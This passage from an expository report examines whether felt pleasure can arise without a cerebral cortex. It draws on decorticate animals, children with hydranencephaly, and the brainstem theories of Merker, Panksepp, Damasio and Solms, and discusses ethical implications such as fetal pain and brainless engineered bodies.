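# Pleasure without a cortex: brainstem theories of feeling and the evidence from decorticate animals and hydranencephaly

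## The question and the terms it needs

Hydranencephaly is a rare condition in which a fetus loses most of both cerebral hemispheres, the two large halves of the brain, and fluid fills the space. Some children born with it live for years. *Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) reports a survey of 108 caregivers of such children, which included a question about whether the child recognises certain voices. One boy's grandmother wrote that he smiles with her and "laughs out loud for his mom".

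That laugh would be unremarkable in most children, but this boy lacks most of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the hemispheres, where most neuroscientists have long assumed that experience arises. Does he feel pleasure when he hears his mother, or do his face and voice produce the outward signs of pleasure without any feeling? If he does feel it, how little of the brain does felt pleasure need? The evidence comes from animals whose cortex researchers have removed, from children like this one, and from adults with brain damage or with electrodes deep in the brain. Interpreting it requires knowing which parts of a brain are missing and which remain.

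### The brain from the bottom up

The brainstem consists of the medulla, pons and midbrain. The medulla sits at the top of the spinal cord and regulates breathing, heart rhythm and blood flow, along with reflexes such as coughing and swallowing. The pons, above it, gives rise to nerves involved in chewing, blinking and facial expressions such as smiling. The midbrain, above the pons, has a part in hearing, movement and responses to changes in the surroundings, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Brain Anatomy and How the Brain Works*. The cerebellum, behind the brainstem, coordinates movement and posture and has little part in this dispute.

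Two parts of the midbrain will come up often. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain's roof, combines sight, hearing and touch to turn an animal towards things. The periaqueductal gray, or PAG, surrounds the midbrain's narrow fluid channel and is central to defence, pain, vocal sounds and play.

The hypothalamus and the thalamus lie just above the midbrain. The pearl-sized hypothalamus controls hunger, thirst, body temperature and the timing of sleep. *Brain Basics*, from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, also describes it as an important emotional centre. The thalamus relays signals to and from the hemispheres.

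The basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells around the thalamus, start and coordinate movements. They are part of the hemispheres but not of the cortex. The textbook chapter *The Brain and Nervous System* places them, with the amygdala, among the structures under the cortex within the cerebrum. "A brain without hemispheres" and "a brain without a cortex" therefore describe different brains, though writers on this subject often use one phrase when they mean the other.

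The cortex is largely responsible for language, planning, abstract thought and detailed perception. Johns Hopkins Medicine puts it at about half the brain's weight, while Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* gives around 75 percent of brain mass. The difference probably depends on whether the white matter, the wiring beneath the surface layer, is counted. The subcortex is everything below the cortex, from the basal ganglia down to the medulla, excluding the cerebellum.

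The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, whose theory started much of the present debate, uses "upper brainstem" for the area from the roof of the midbrain to the region of the hypothalamus. This includes the hypothalamus itself, which most anatomists would not call brainstem. His "cortex" also includes the part of the thalamus that is tied to it. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker (2007) proposed that the upper brainstem is organised for conscious function.

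### Brains with parts missing

Physiologists name an experimental animal by how much of its brain they have removed or disconnected. Doctors classify the human conditions by how they arise and what a scan shows, so the two sets of terms do not match exactly.

| Term | What is missing | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Decorticate animal | The cortex | Basal ganglia, thalamus, hypothalamus, brainstem |
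| Thalamic animal | The cortex and the basal ganglia | Thalamus, hypothalamus, brainstem |
| Decerebrate animal | Any working connection between the brainstem and the parts above the midbrain | Midbrain, pons and medulla, working on their own |
| Hydranencephaly | Most of both hemispheres, with fluid in their place | Usually brainstem, cerebellum and thalamus, often basal ganglia, some scraps of cortex |
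| Anencephaly | The hemispheres and much of the skull and scalp | Malformed tissue, sometimes a rudimentary brainstem |
| Hydrocephalus | Often nothing: excess fluid stretches and presses on the hemispheres | The cortex, as a thin rim in severe cases |

Most decorticate animals lost their cortex to surgery, but an animal can also grow up without ever developing one. *Human brain tissue grows and connects inside engineered mice* (Delange, 2026) describes mice that researchers engineered to lack a cerebral cortex and then implanted with small clumps of human brain tissue.

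Decorticate and thalamic animals keep the whole of what Merker calls the upper brainstem. A decerebrate animal keeps its midbrain, including the PAG, but the cut separates the midbrain from the hypothalamus and so divides the region that Merker's theory concerns. If a decerebrate animal showed no sign of feeling, that would be only weak evidence against the theory.

Hydranencephaly most often seems to follow a blockage of the internal carotid arteries, which feed most of the hemispheres. Pavone, Praticò and colleagues (2014), in *Hydranencephaly*, report that the loss of cortex is massive but seldom complete. Patches usually survive where other arteries reach, at the back and underside of the hemispheres and along the midline, though this tissue may look scarred or otherwise abnormal under the microscope. They list the basal ganglia among the parts usually spared, whereas the anaesthesia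 case report *Unveiling what is absent within* says that often only the brainstem and thalamus are left. Both descriptions can be true of different children, so one child's brain may resemble that of a decorticate animal and another's that of a thalamic animal. The paediatric neurologist Brian Neville (2003), in *Hydranencephaly*, reserves the word "true" for the severe form and notes that some babies with the diagnosis have more surviving tissue than in that form and may develop further. The diagnosis alone therefore does not establish how much brain a particular child has.

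Hydranencephaly is most easily confused with hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up inside the brain and can press the cortex into a thin layer against the skull. A scan can then look almost empty, but the cortex is still there and can recover. Pavone and colleagues describe a study of ten newborns, five with each condition, followed for 4 to 23 months. The five with severe hydrocephalus improved after receiving a shunt, a tube that drains the fluid. The five with hydranencephaly did not improve, despite aggressive surgery. A person who lives well with a nearly empty-looking scan may therefore have a working cortex, and so is poor evidence that anyone can feel without one.

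Anencephaly begins earlier than hydranencephaly. The neural tube, the fold of tissue that becomes the brain and spinal cord, fails to close at its head end between the third and fourth weeks of pregnancy, and the infant dies before birth or within hours or days of it. In hydranencephaly the skull is intact, and the damage usually comes later, probably in the second trimester, to hemispheres that have already begun to form. MSD Manuals, a widely used medical reference, nonetheless classes hydranencephaly as a type of anencephaly. The label matters because doctors and parents can read on BrainFacts, a public information site, that the lack of a functioning cerebrum permanently rules out consciousness in infants with anencephaly. That principle would also rule out consciousness in the laughing boy, but it is disputed.

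### Wakefulness, pleasure reactions and felt pleasure

An observer who says that a child "responds happily" may have run together three different things.

Wakefulness, the state that alternates with sleep, depends on the brainstem. In 1949 the physiologists Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun found that stimulating certain cell groups in the pons and midbrain activates the whole cortex, and later work showed that damage there can leave an animal in a coma. Being awake does not guarantee that one is experiencing anything. In an absence seizure, a brief epileptic attack, a person stays upright with a vacant look, sometimes keeps moving or talking automatically, and afterwards does not remember the gap. Neurologists describe patients in a vegetative state as awake without awareness, and in 1994 a task force of medical societies gave hydranencephaly as an example of that state.

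A pleasure reaction is behaviour or physiology that normally goes with pleasure, such as smiling, or licking the lips at a sweet taste. It can be observed, but it may occur without any experience of pleasure, as when a bored guest smiles politely.

Felt pleasure is pleasure that someone experiences. Only the person who has it has direct access to it. Adults can tell others about it, but the boy cannot. The same is true of unpleasant feelings. A child may cry and stiffen at an injection, but that does not settle whether the injection hurts. Researchers use "affect" for emotions, moods and bodily feelings taken together, and "valence" for how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Both words are used to describe behaviour as well as experience, so this report adds "felt" wherever it means experience.

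Felt pleasure in this sense does not require thinking about oneself, or even noticing that one is pleased. Merker borrows a four-step scale from Indian tradition that runs from the bare experience "This" to "So this is I who am affected by this which is so." He counts every step as conscious. Someone absorbed in a piece of music, with no thought of herself, is conscious but on one of the lower steps. The question about the boy is whether he is anywhere on the scale, and showing that he is not at the top would not answer it.

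His grandmother's remark is good evidence that he was awake and that he produced a selective pleasure reaction, since she reports a laugh for his mother and a smile for herself. Concluding that he felt pleasure requires a further inference, and the two sides disagree about what could justify it.

### Enabling and constituting

Virtually all neuroscientists accept that damage to certain parts of the brainstem abolishes consciousness, but they disagree about why. A part of the brain *enables* experience if it only powers or switches on whatever produces the experience, and *constitutes* experience if its own activity is part of it. Unplugging a television removes the picture even though the electricity only enables it; the changing light on the screen constitutes it.

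Scientific American compares the brainstem's role in cortical theories to that of a power supply. Merker describes four possible schemes, three of which involve a working cortex that the brainstem has to activate. In two of these three, the activity that makes up experience happens in the cortex, either through the cortex's own connections or by way of a relay such as the thalamus. In the other, the brainstem supplies an essential part of that activity while it interacts with the cortex. The fourth scheme is for brains that have lost their cortex, where the brainstem alone supports a basic form of consciousness.

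Coma after brainstem damage fits all of these accounts, because feeling would be lost whether the brainstem produces it or only enables the cortex to do so. The informative case is the reverse, in which the cortex is gone and the brainstem still works. Decorticate animals and children with hydranencephaly are therefore central to the argument, but it is hard to settle because none of them can report what they feel.

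The subcortical view is that the subcortex, above all the upper brainstem, can produce felt affect without the cortex. Merker and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms are among its best-known defenders. The philosopher Matthias Michel defends the cortical view, which is that no experience, including felt affect, occurs without the cortex or an equivalent structure, such as the pallium in birds.

### What turns on the answer

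The most immediate consequences are for the children. Andersson's *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?* (2020) asks what care would respect their human rights if they are conscious. Comfort and company would then matter for the child's own sake, and pain relief during a procedure would relieve felt pain as well as calm reflexes. Survival past five is becoming more common, so anaesthetists can expect to treat these children more often.

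Fetal pain raises a similar issue. Many doctors hold that a fetus cannot feel pain before about 24 weeks of pregnancy, because the nerve connections that carry signals to the cortex are not yet in place. If the subcortical view is correct, this reasoning fails, and pain could begin earlier, once the deeper structures work well enough.

A newer concern is the deliberate growing of bodies without a conscious brain. In *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), scientists proposed using stem cells to make "bodyoids", human or animal bodies with no possibility of consciousness, for research, transplants and meat. In *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow 'Organ Sacks' to Replace Animal Testing* (Wired, 2026), Mullin reported that R3 Bio, a San Francisco Bay Area company, was pitching structures with all the usual organs except a brain.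 They would first replace laboratory animals, and the long-term goal was human versions. According to Futurism's *Meat Space*, an MIT Technology Review investigation published on 30 March 2026 reported that the founders' private ambition was to make whole "brainless clones" into which old or ill people could one day have their own brains transplanted.

R3 Bio answered that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture, not with live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) pointed out that this statement did not address whether the coverage was accurate.

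The ethical case for such bodies depends on how much brain they would have. The bioethicist Hank Greely told Wired that people would be "pretty comfortable" thinking that an entity with no brain at all cannot feel pain. But the medulla drives breathing, so a body would need some brainstem to breathe on its own. According to Scientific American, the proposed clones would lack a cortex, but it is unclear how much of the rest of the brain they would keep. On the cortical view, they would feel nothing, but on the subcortical view, a clone that kept its upper brainstem might be able to suffer.

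The most speculative case is hedonium, hypothetical matter organised to produce as much felt pleasure as possible from given resources. How much it could produce depends partly on whether felt pleasure needs less machinery than thinking does.

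## The case that feeling arises in the brainstem

The modern argument that feeling needs less of the brain than most neuroscientists suppose began with epilepsy surgery. In the 1940s and early 1950s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper treated people with hard-to-treat epilepsy by removing the part of the cortex where the seizures started. The patients had only a local anaesthetic and stayed awake. Penfield stimulated the exposed cortex with a weak current and asked the patient what happened, which showed him the areas he had to spare. He then kept talking with the patient while he cut out the faulty tissue. Merker, whose own theory grew out of this work, reports that Penfield and Jasper's 1954 book draws on 750 such operations. Some of the removals were very large, but none interrupted the patient's consciousness. Patients who had an entire hemisphere removed lost particular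 abilities and kinds of information but remained conscious.

The seizures supported the same conclusion. Penfield's current sometimes set one off by accident, and over the years he and Jasper saw every kind of seizure this way except one with the full electrical pattern of an absence seizure. That pattern, about three spikes and waves a second, begins in both hemispheres at the same instant, and Jasper had already evoked it in cats by stimulating the middle of the thalamus. Because absence seizures take away consciousness and start on both sides at once, they suggested a single source between the hemispheres and connected to both.

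Penfield and Jasper called this source the "centrencephalic system". They placed it, rather vaguely, in the midbrain and the neighbouring parts of the thalamus, and held that the brain completes its highest integration there. On this view the system controls the cortex, although it lies beneath it. They did not think it could work alone, writing that it "functions normally only by means of employment of various cortical areas".

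All their patients kept a good deal of cortex. The operations therefore count against any theory that makes one of the removed regions indispensable, but a defender of the cortical view can say that the remaining cortex was enough. Merker grants that adults who lose massive amounts of cortex on both sides usually end up in a vegetative state. He answers that such damage also disrupts the brainstem, which normally receives much of its input from the cortex.

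The best support for this answer is a 1966 experiment on cats. James Sprague removed the visual areas from one side of the cortex, and the cats stopped responding to anything in the opposite half of their field of view. When he then removed the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain, on the other side, they began turning towards objects in the blind field again. A small cut through the fibres joining the two colliculi had the same effect. The usual explanation is that losing the cortex upsets the balance between the colliculi, so that inhibition from elsewhere in the midbrain suppresses one of them, and the second injury partly lifts that inhibition. Some of the blindness therefore came from an undamaged part of the brainstem working abnormally after the cortex was injured. But the cats recovered only the ability to turn towards moving things and approach them, and still could not tell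 patterns apart. The experiment makes it plausible that a vegetative adult's brainstem is not working normally, but it does not show that a normally working brainstem would produce feeling.

### Merker: settling what to do next

Penfield and Jasper proposed where experience arises but did not explain how activity there could amount to experience. Merker offers an explanation, starting from a problem that every moving animal faces.

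An animal has several needs and can usually serve only one at a time. The things that would meet those needs are scattered around it and keep changing, as do its own position, movement and remaining energy. A thirsty deer, for example, might have one pool ahead of it, another behind, and a wolf near the closer one. The better choice of pool depends on how thirsty the deer is, how frightened it is and which way it is already running. The animal has to rank its needs, pick a target and pick a movement, and the best answer to each of these problems depends on the other two. Merker calls this dependency the "selection triangle".

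Merker argues that an animal gains a great deal if its brain can work out the three answers together, in real time. This is difficult because a level of thirst, the direction of a sound and the angle of a neck have no common unit. He proposes that a spatial simulation would make them comparable. In it, a model body moves inside a model world, both laid out in the same coordinates, and the animal's needs influence the outcome.

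Merker finds the parts for such a simulation close together in the midbrain. The superior colliculus represents the world in maps for sight, hearing and touch, which are stacked in layers so that matching points line up. The substantia nigra, a midbrain cell group that passes on the output of the basal ganglia, sends information about possible actions to the colliculus's middle layers. Information about needs comes from the hypothalamus and from the PAG, which lies directly beneath the colliculus and has two-way connections with it.

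Such a model needs a viewpoint, which Merker places inside the modeled head, near the eyes. He thinks this is where we find ourselves when we are conscious. In experiments, people locate themselves at a single point behind the bridge of the nose, from which they seem to look out through one opening in the front of the head. Someone really looking out from there would see the inside of their own skull. Merker takes the opening to be a convenience of the model, and a sign that the body and world we experience are models too. In his account, the model simulates the actual present, and other parts of the brain add the ability to imagine anything else.

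In Merker's account, feelings are the needs that bear on the next action. Breathing, for example, is automatic and goes unnoticed as long as the gases in the blood stay within their normal range. Once they leave that range, a person feels suffocation and panic. Automatic changes in breathing cannot remove food from the throat or get a person out of a pit full of carbon dioxide, so the state of the blood becomes relevant to the choice of target and action. Merker thinks this is why it becomes a feeling. The example doesn't require intelligence, and he insists that consciousness depends on how the parts are arranged, not on how many there are. He calls the state that this midbrain arrangement supports "primary consciousness". He thinks the model began as little more than a blank screen with moving spots on it, and that the cortex later filled it in.

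He places the decisive step in the upper brainstem rather than the cortex mainly for anatomical reasons. Every nerve that moves a muscle starts at the level of the midbrain or below, so the hemispheres can affect behaviour only through the narrow stalk that joins the midbrain to the region above it. The hemispheres handle enormous amounts of information in parallel, while an animal does more or less one thing at a time, so the information must be drastically reduced on the way down. The old machinery for choosing actions sits exactly where this reduction must happen. As far as anyone knows, the remote ancestors of vertebrates had a counterpart of the midbrain and the region just above it but no hemispheres, so when hemispheres evolved, they could feed into a system that already worked.

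The bottleneck shows that all signals must pass through this region, but not that they are combined there. Some fibres run straight from the motor cortex to the motor neurons without stopping in the midbrain. Merker acknowledges this but replies that these fibres are a small share of the cortex's output and serve only certain fine movements. In a comment printed with the article, Francisco Barceló and Robert Knight object that Merker's diagrams leave out a direct pathway to the colliculus from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They put the prefrontal cortex at the top of the hierarchy of control. In another comment, Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues point out that cells in the colliculus respond to movement and changes in brightness but hardly at all to what an object is. They find it difficult to think of a conscious process with no identifiable things in it. Their objection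 matters more for conscious sight than for feelings such as hunger and contentment, which need no identifiable things.

The effects of damage to the proposed centre are harder for Merker's theory to explain. Monkeys without a working colliculus still move their eyes to targets, though with less variety, and they are hard to distract. Merker also gives a large role to the zona incerta, a group of mostly inhibitory cells beneath the thalamus that connects with about fifty other structures, and he suggests that the final arbitration may happen there. Yet rats with damage to it show no conspicuous deficit. He compares these animals to a well-organised army that carries on after losing its commander. This is a reasonable account of their behaviour, but if the simulation is where experience happens, an animal that has lost it should experience little or nothing, however well it behaves. The same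 behaviour in decorticate animals would then not be evidence of experience.

The theory predicts that the content of consciousness never changes without activity in this midbrain system, even when the eyes stay still, and researchers can test this in people. Merker cites a 2006 brain-imaging study by Watkins and colleagues that used an illusion combining sight and sound. The colliculus was active when people experienced the illusion, although the stimuli were identical on the trials when they did not. Everyone in the study had a working cortex, so the result links the colliculus to experience but does not show that it can produce experience without the cortex.

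### Panksepp: circuits for emotions

Jaak Panksepp (1943–2017), an Estonian-born neuroscientist, approached the brainstem by studying emotion. He electrically stimulated sites in animals' brains, gave drugs and destroyed tissue, as *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) summarises. From the results he mapped seven "primary emotional systems" that mammals share. He wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words.

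| System | What it drives a mammal to do |
|---|---|
| SEEKING | Explore, forage and pursue goals |
| LUST | Mate |
| CARE | Look after its young |
| PLAY | Chase and wrestle with companions, mostly when young |
| FEAR | Escape from threats and avoid them |
| RAGE | Fight whatever blocks or restrains it |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Call for lost companions and get back to them |

*Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026), a sympathetic account written for psychiatrists, describes each system as having its own chemistry, sites and pattern of movement and bodily arousal. All of the systems run through the subcortex.

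Panksepp argued that the subcortical circuits that produce emotional behaviour also produce feelings. A weak current applied to the right spot in the hypothalamus or midbrain sets off a complete, natural-looking emotional act, whereas stimulation higher up or lower down tends to produce only fragments of one. When animals can control the current, they readily switch it on if it drives a positive system and immediately switch it off if it drives a negative one. It is hard to see why they would do this if the current only moved their muscles. Panksepp concluded that the stimulation puts the animal in a good or bad state.

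Pleasure was prominent in this work. *The Neuropsychoanalytic Approach* recounts how Panksepp listened to rats with equipment that picks up high-pitched sound and discovered that they make calls he interpreted as laughter. *The Role of Nature and Nurture for Individual Differences* reports that stimulating mapped brain regions evokes laughter-like play calls in animals. *The Emergence of Psychoanalytic Metaneuropsychology* quotes Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven describing PLAY as "social joy". The grandmother described something close to this in the boy who laughs for his mother.

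White writes that the animals' choices are not learned and can only come from a response wired in beforehand. This goes too far, because an animal has to learn that a lever delivers the current, even if it doesn't have to learn whether the current is worth having. An observer can judge that worth by whether the animal acts to repeat a state or to end it, but this doesn't show whether the animal feels the state. These animals also usually have a cortex, which the stimulation may reach. Some decorticate animals still work for brain stimulation, so the behaviour doesn't require a cortex, but whether they feel the state remains an open question.

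Panksepp also drew on surgery like Penfield's, in which stimulating the exposed cortex of awake patients evoked sensations, movements and memories but did not reliably evoke emotions. He reasoned that if the cortex generated affect, stimulating it should evoke affect. But stimulating the cortex's most highly connected regions seldom makes patients report any change at all, as a large set of such tests in Coppola (2023), *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, illustrates. An electric current may be too crude to imitate the organised activity of those regions, in which case the absence of emotion is only weak evidence about where emotion comes from.

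### Damasio: the condition of the body

The neurologist Antonio Damasio starts with homeostasis, the process that keeps temperature, blood sugar, salt, oxygen and much else within the narrow limits the body needs to stay alive. Hunger, thirst, pain and well-being reflect how that process is going, and Damasio calls them homeostatic feelings. In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, he and Hanna Damasio describe these feelings as the "inaugural" events of consciousness, on which everything else builds.

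How information about the body's condition reaches the brain is fairly well known. The vagus nerve connects the brainstem with the heart, lungs, stomach, intestines and liver. About 80 percent of its fibres carry signals towards the brain, according to Singer and Damasio's *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (2025). The endings of these fibres detect organ stretching, blood acidity, temperature or irritation. The fibres finish in the nucleus tractus solitarius, a group of cells in the medulla arranged as a map of the internal organs. The information then passes to the parabrachial nucleus in the pons and eventually to the insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain that contains another map. Many neuroscientists attribute bodily feeling to the insula, but Singer and Damasio think that feeling has its roots in the brainstem, where the first map is.

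They think a map of the stomach is felt, while so much of what the brain registers is not, because of the type of nerve fibre involved. Most fibres that serve sight, deliberate movement and language are wrapped in a fatty sheath called myelin, which insulates them, speeds up their signals and keeps those signals close to all-or-nothing pulses. In mammals, about 80 percent of vagal fibres have no myelin and the rest have only a little. Chemicals in the surrounding tissue can therefore act on the bare fibres along their length, and part of the signal can vary smoothly. Because the fibres are packed together, the electrical field of one may also influence its neighbours (ephaptic coupling). A few brain regions also lack the barrier that keeps most substances in the blood out of the rest of the brain. One of them, the area postrema, detects poisons in the blood and can trigger vomiting.

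Singer and Damasio conclude that body and nervous system "comingle". The nerves that register the state of the gut are bathed in the gut's chemistry, whereas an eye is separate from the tree it looks at. *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious* quotes Damasio as saying that these nerves' signalling is "not really separate from the body that hosts them". He thinks this is why a feeling belongs to its owner in a way that a sight does not.

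Experiments have confirmed that several substances, including serotonin and acetylcholine, take part in this kind of signalling in the vagus nerve, but Singer and Damasio acknowledge that nobody has yet confirmed ephaptic coupling in the system that monitors the body. The gap between mixed, slow signalling and feeling is harder to close. Singer and Damasio describe the signalling in detail, but they assume from the start that the resulting states are "spontaneously conscious". They defend this assumption by arguing that a feeling could not guide an organism that did not know about it. However, many bodily signals guide the organism without its knowing about them.

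### Solms: needs that compete

Blood pressure can be dangerously high for years without causing any sensation, although the vagus nerve carries information from pressure sensors. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, uses this example to show that homeostasis is not enough for feeling. His theory adds a condition meant to distinguish the regulation we feel from the regulation we do not.

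Solms argues that because people can perceive, remember and learn without being aware of it, no explanation of those abilities will explain why experience sometimes comes with them. He thinks feeling is different, asking "who ever heard of an unconscious feeling"? If affect is felt by its nature, then whatever explains affect explains at least one kind of experience. An opponent can accept this definition and deny that decorticate animals have affect in that sense. These animals would still have something that steers them towards food and away from pain, but whether it is felt would be in dispute.

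Solms adds uncertainty as a condition for feeling. A body has many needs, each of which must stay within a limit. They cannot be combined into a single total, because a surplus of water does not make up for a lack of air. Their relative importance also shifts, so hunger may outweigh tiredness only up to some level, or only in some places. Reflexes can manage these needs in predictable situations. In a new situation, the animal has to make a choice whose consequences it cannot foresee, so it needs a running measure of whether things are getting better or worse for each need. Solms proposes that feeling is this measure. Each need has its own quality of feeling because the needs must stay distinct, so thirst does not feel like cold. Rising uncertainty about a need is unpleasant and falling uncertainty is pleasant.

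He put this into mathematics with Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind the "free-energy principle". Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, present their account as an approach to the philosophical problem of why there is experience at all. Free energy here is a statistical quantity, which rises as the signals a system receives depart from the ones it expects. For a single signal, the version in Solms's 2019 article comes to this:

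- Error: e = Φ(M) − ψ(Q)
- Free energy: F = ½ (ω·e² − log ω)
- Action: dM/dt = −∂F/∂M
- Perception: dQ/dt = −∂F/∂Q
- Precision: dω/dt = −∂F/∂ω = ½ (1/ω − e²)

M is what the system is doing, and Φ(M) is the signal its senses then deliver. Q is the system's estimate of the state of the world or the body, and ψ(Q) is the signal that this estimate predicts. The error e is the difference between the two signals. The precision ω is the weight the system gives to the error. This weight should be large if the sensory signal is reliable and small if it is noisy.

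The second line turns the error into a penalty, which is higher when a large error carries more weight. The system can't avoid the penalty by giving every error no weight, because the term −log ω would then grow without limit. In the last three lines, the system changes whatever it can in the direction that lowers the penalty. It can act so that the signal comes to match the prediction, as a person does by shivering when cold, or revise its estimate so that the prediction comes to match the signal. In both cases the size of the change is proportional to ω times e, so an error with no weight causes no change.

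It can also adjust the weight, ω. In the last line, ω reaches equilibrium at 1/e². If errors stay at 2, the weight settles at 1/4; if they shrink to 1/2, it rises to 4. Solms matches the three kinds of change to action, perception and affect, so on his account feeling is the adjustment of ω.

Solms places the leftover error from each round of acting and perceiving in the PAG, where he thinks all the circuits for affect end. The brainstem's arousal nuclei then change the weights by releasing substances such as noradrenaline, dopamine and serotonin, which make nerve cells more or less responsive. Most neuroscientists say this activity merely enables the cortex to be conscious. Solms accepts their description of what the nuclei do to the cortex, but he thinks the regulating is itself the elementary experience. In his view, the cortex holds that experience steady and attaches it to objects, so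 that simply feeling bad becomes feeling bad about something.

The equations describe how a system could weigh its errors, but nothing in them indicates that the weighing is felt. They also contain only one error, so the competition between needs, which is supposed to make feeling necessary, has to be added separately. Uncertainty about the future, which Solms links to pleasure and displeasure, must also be added. He accepts that one can imagine an organism or a machine in which all the weights are set automatically and nothing is felt. He answers the objection that the whole process might run without feeling by saying that walking does not strictly require legs either, yet vertebrates walk on legs. This is a fair defence against the charge that the theory is impossible, but it gives no reason to think the theory is true.

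The mathematics does not locate feeling in the brainstem either. Physiologists usually associate precision with the responsiveness of nerve cells in the cortex, as Solms notes, and the formula would fit equally well if feeling needed both the brainstem nuclei and the cortical cells whose responsiveness they set. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review by outsiders, traces how he gets from the mathematics to the brainstem. He relies on children with hydranencephaly, who appear capable of affect, and infers that feeling must arise in the parts of the brain they still have. Solms also argues that if a brain region produces a function, destroying the region should destroy the function, and that this is true of feeling and the core of the brainstem but not of feeling and the cortex. The cortical view also predicts that destroying the core of the brainstem would abolish feeling, so his argument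 depends on feeling surviving the loss of the cortex, and the evidence for that comes from the decorticate animals and the children.

### How little might be enough

Unlike the theories described so far, *When does consciousness arise?* (Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull, 2026) gives a definite list of parts. It proposes that two systems together form "the minimal neural architecture for sentient awareness". The first is the ascending arousal network, more than two dozen cell groups spread through the brainstem, which keeps an animal awake and responsive. The second is the PAG, which makes the waking state pleasant or unpleasant.

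Most of their direct evidence for the PAG's role comes from damage. Extensive destruction of it on both sides abolishes almost every behavioural sign of consciousness in several mammals, and in a few recorded human cases. Damage confined to it can leave an animal awake but without emotional expression, which one group of researchers calls an "affective blank stare". The theory predicts this, but the same would happen if the PAG were needed only to express emotion, since it controls calls, postures and changes in heart rate, and an animal that cannot express a feeling looks much like an animal without one. The word "minimal" also implies that the arousal network and the PAG are sufficient for feeling. Destroying one part of an otherwise whole brain can show that the part is necessary, but showing sufficiency would require finding feeling in a brain with little else in it.

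The paper is mainly about when feeling begins. The brainstem develops early. Its serotonin cells start to appear at about seven weeks of pregnancy, its basic structure is in place by the middle weeks, and it is nearly complete at birth, when the cortex has barely begun to acquire myelin. Sal-Sarria and colleagues borrow Singer and Damasio's argument that if feeling relies on fibres that need no myelin, the lack of myelin in a fetus's cortex is not evidence against feeling. They suggest that a primitive form of feeling may emerge in the third trimester, which begins at about 28 weeks. Many doctors rule out pain only before 24 weeks, so the proposal would change the reason for thinking that a fetus can feel, but would not make the date earlier.

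Coppola compared the evidence on whether the cortex, the subcortex or the cerebellum is enough for experience, without favouring any of them at the outset. Brain imaging was of limited help because activity in all three differs between conscious and unconscious people, which could reflect what causes consciousness, what follows from it, or what merely depends on the same supply. Evidence from stimulation and damage was more useful. Changes in any of the three could alter experience, but stimulating the subcortex had the most extreme effects, and only damage to the oldest regions seemed to remove experience completely. Medical textbooks do list widespread destruction of the cortex on both sides as a cause of coma, but Coppola found that the reported cases were mostly due to poisoning or metabolic failure, which are likely to harm the deeper structures as well.

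After reviewing animals and people without a cortex, Coppola concludes "tentatively" that the subcortex is sufficient for a basic form of experience. He cautions that the behaviour might occur without experience, and that the few studies of decorticate monkeys provide too little evidence for a firm conclusion. He also thinks that a brain that develops with a cortex may come to depend on it. If so, a child with hydranencephaly could be conscious even if an adult who suddenly lost the same tissue was not. Coppola calls Merker's work foundational to his article and thanks Damasio for comments, so his agreement with them is not independent.

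Partial agreement from people outside the group may count for more. The philosophers Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, accept a non-cortical kind of consciousness they call basic arousal. It includes pain and pleasure without focused attention, which is all the subcortical view claims about felt pleasure. They hold that attention-guided experience requires the cortex, but they differ from Merker less than they suggest, because he too thinks the cortex elaborates what we are conscious of.

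Newen and Montemayor's account of what pain is for resembles Merker's suffocation example. A person pulls their hand off a hot stove before feeling anything, so the reflex does not need the pain. But the hand keeps hurting, and the person protects it while it heals. Newen and Montemayor also cite an experiment in which researchers woke anaesthetised macaques by stimulating part of the thalamus. The animals reacted to pain but could not manage tasks that needed focused attention. Since the macaques' cortex was intact and may well have woken up too, the experiment is better evidence for the distinction between two levels of consciousness than for a non-cortical source of the lower one.

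### Where the four theories part

Merker, Panksepp, Damasio and Solms agree that the cortex is not necessary for felt affect, and they borrow from one another. According to Solms, Damasio moved the source of feeling to the brainstem partly because of Panksepp's findings, and Solms builds on all three. But they mean different places by "the brainstem". Merker's simulation centres on the roof of the midbrain and its links with the PAG and the hypothalamus. Panksepp's systems are long circuits that run between the midbrain and the regions above it. Damasio's first map of the body is in the medulla, well below Merker's region. Solms gives the leading role to the PAG and the arousal nuclei.

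A decerebrate animal could, in principle, help to tell the theories apart. It keeps Damasio's body maps, the PAG and much of the arousal network, so Damasio and Solms have some reason to expect it to feel. But it has lost its link to the hypothalamus, and with it one of the main sources of needs in Merker's triangle and a large part of the circuits that Panksepp mapped. Coppola reports that cats can show the complete behaviour of anger if they keep the hypothalamus, but not if the cut is lower. If emotional behaviour is a guide to feeling, this favours Merker and Panksepp. Damasio could answer that a cat too disorganised to show anger may still feel ill.

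They also disagree about what makes a state felt, as their explanations of play show. A young rat that is fed, rested and safe will seek out a wrestling match whose course it cannot predict. Panksepp can explain this easily, because he treats PLAY as a source of joy in its own right. Damasio has to explain the joy as a pattern of changes in the body's condition. Solms can count play as a need like the others, so that the pleasure lies in satisfying it, but because he equates pleasure with falling uncertainty, he then has to explain why rats seek out unpredictable play. Merker holds that any such urge will be felt if it bears on what to do next, but he says little about why some felt urges are pleasant and others are not.

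The theories differ in what they require for pleasure to exist. For Merker, felt pleasure requires a model of a body in a world, seen from a point of view. Damasio requires a living body whose chemistry mixes with its nerves, and Solms requires a set of needs that can go unmet. Panksepp's theory comes closest to allowing pleasure from a single circuit, but he found his positive emotional systems in whole animals that had something to look for or someone to play with.

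## The case that feeling needs the cortex

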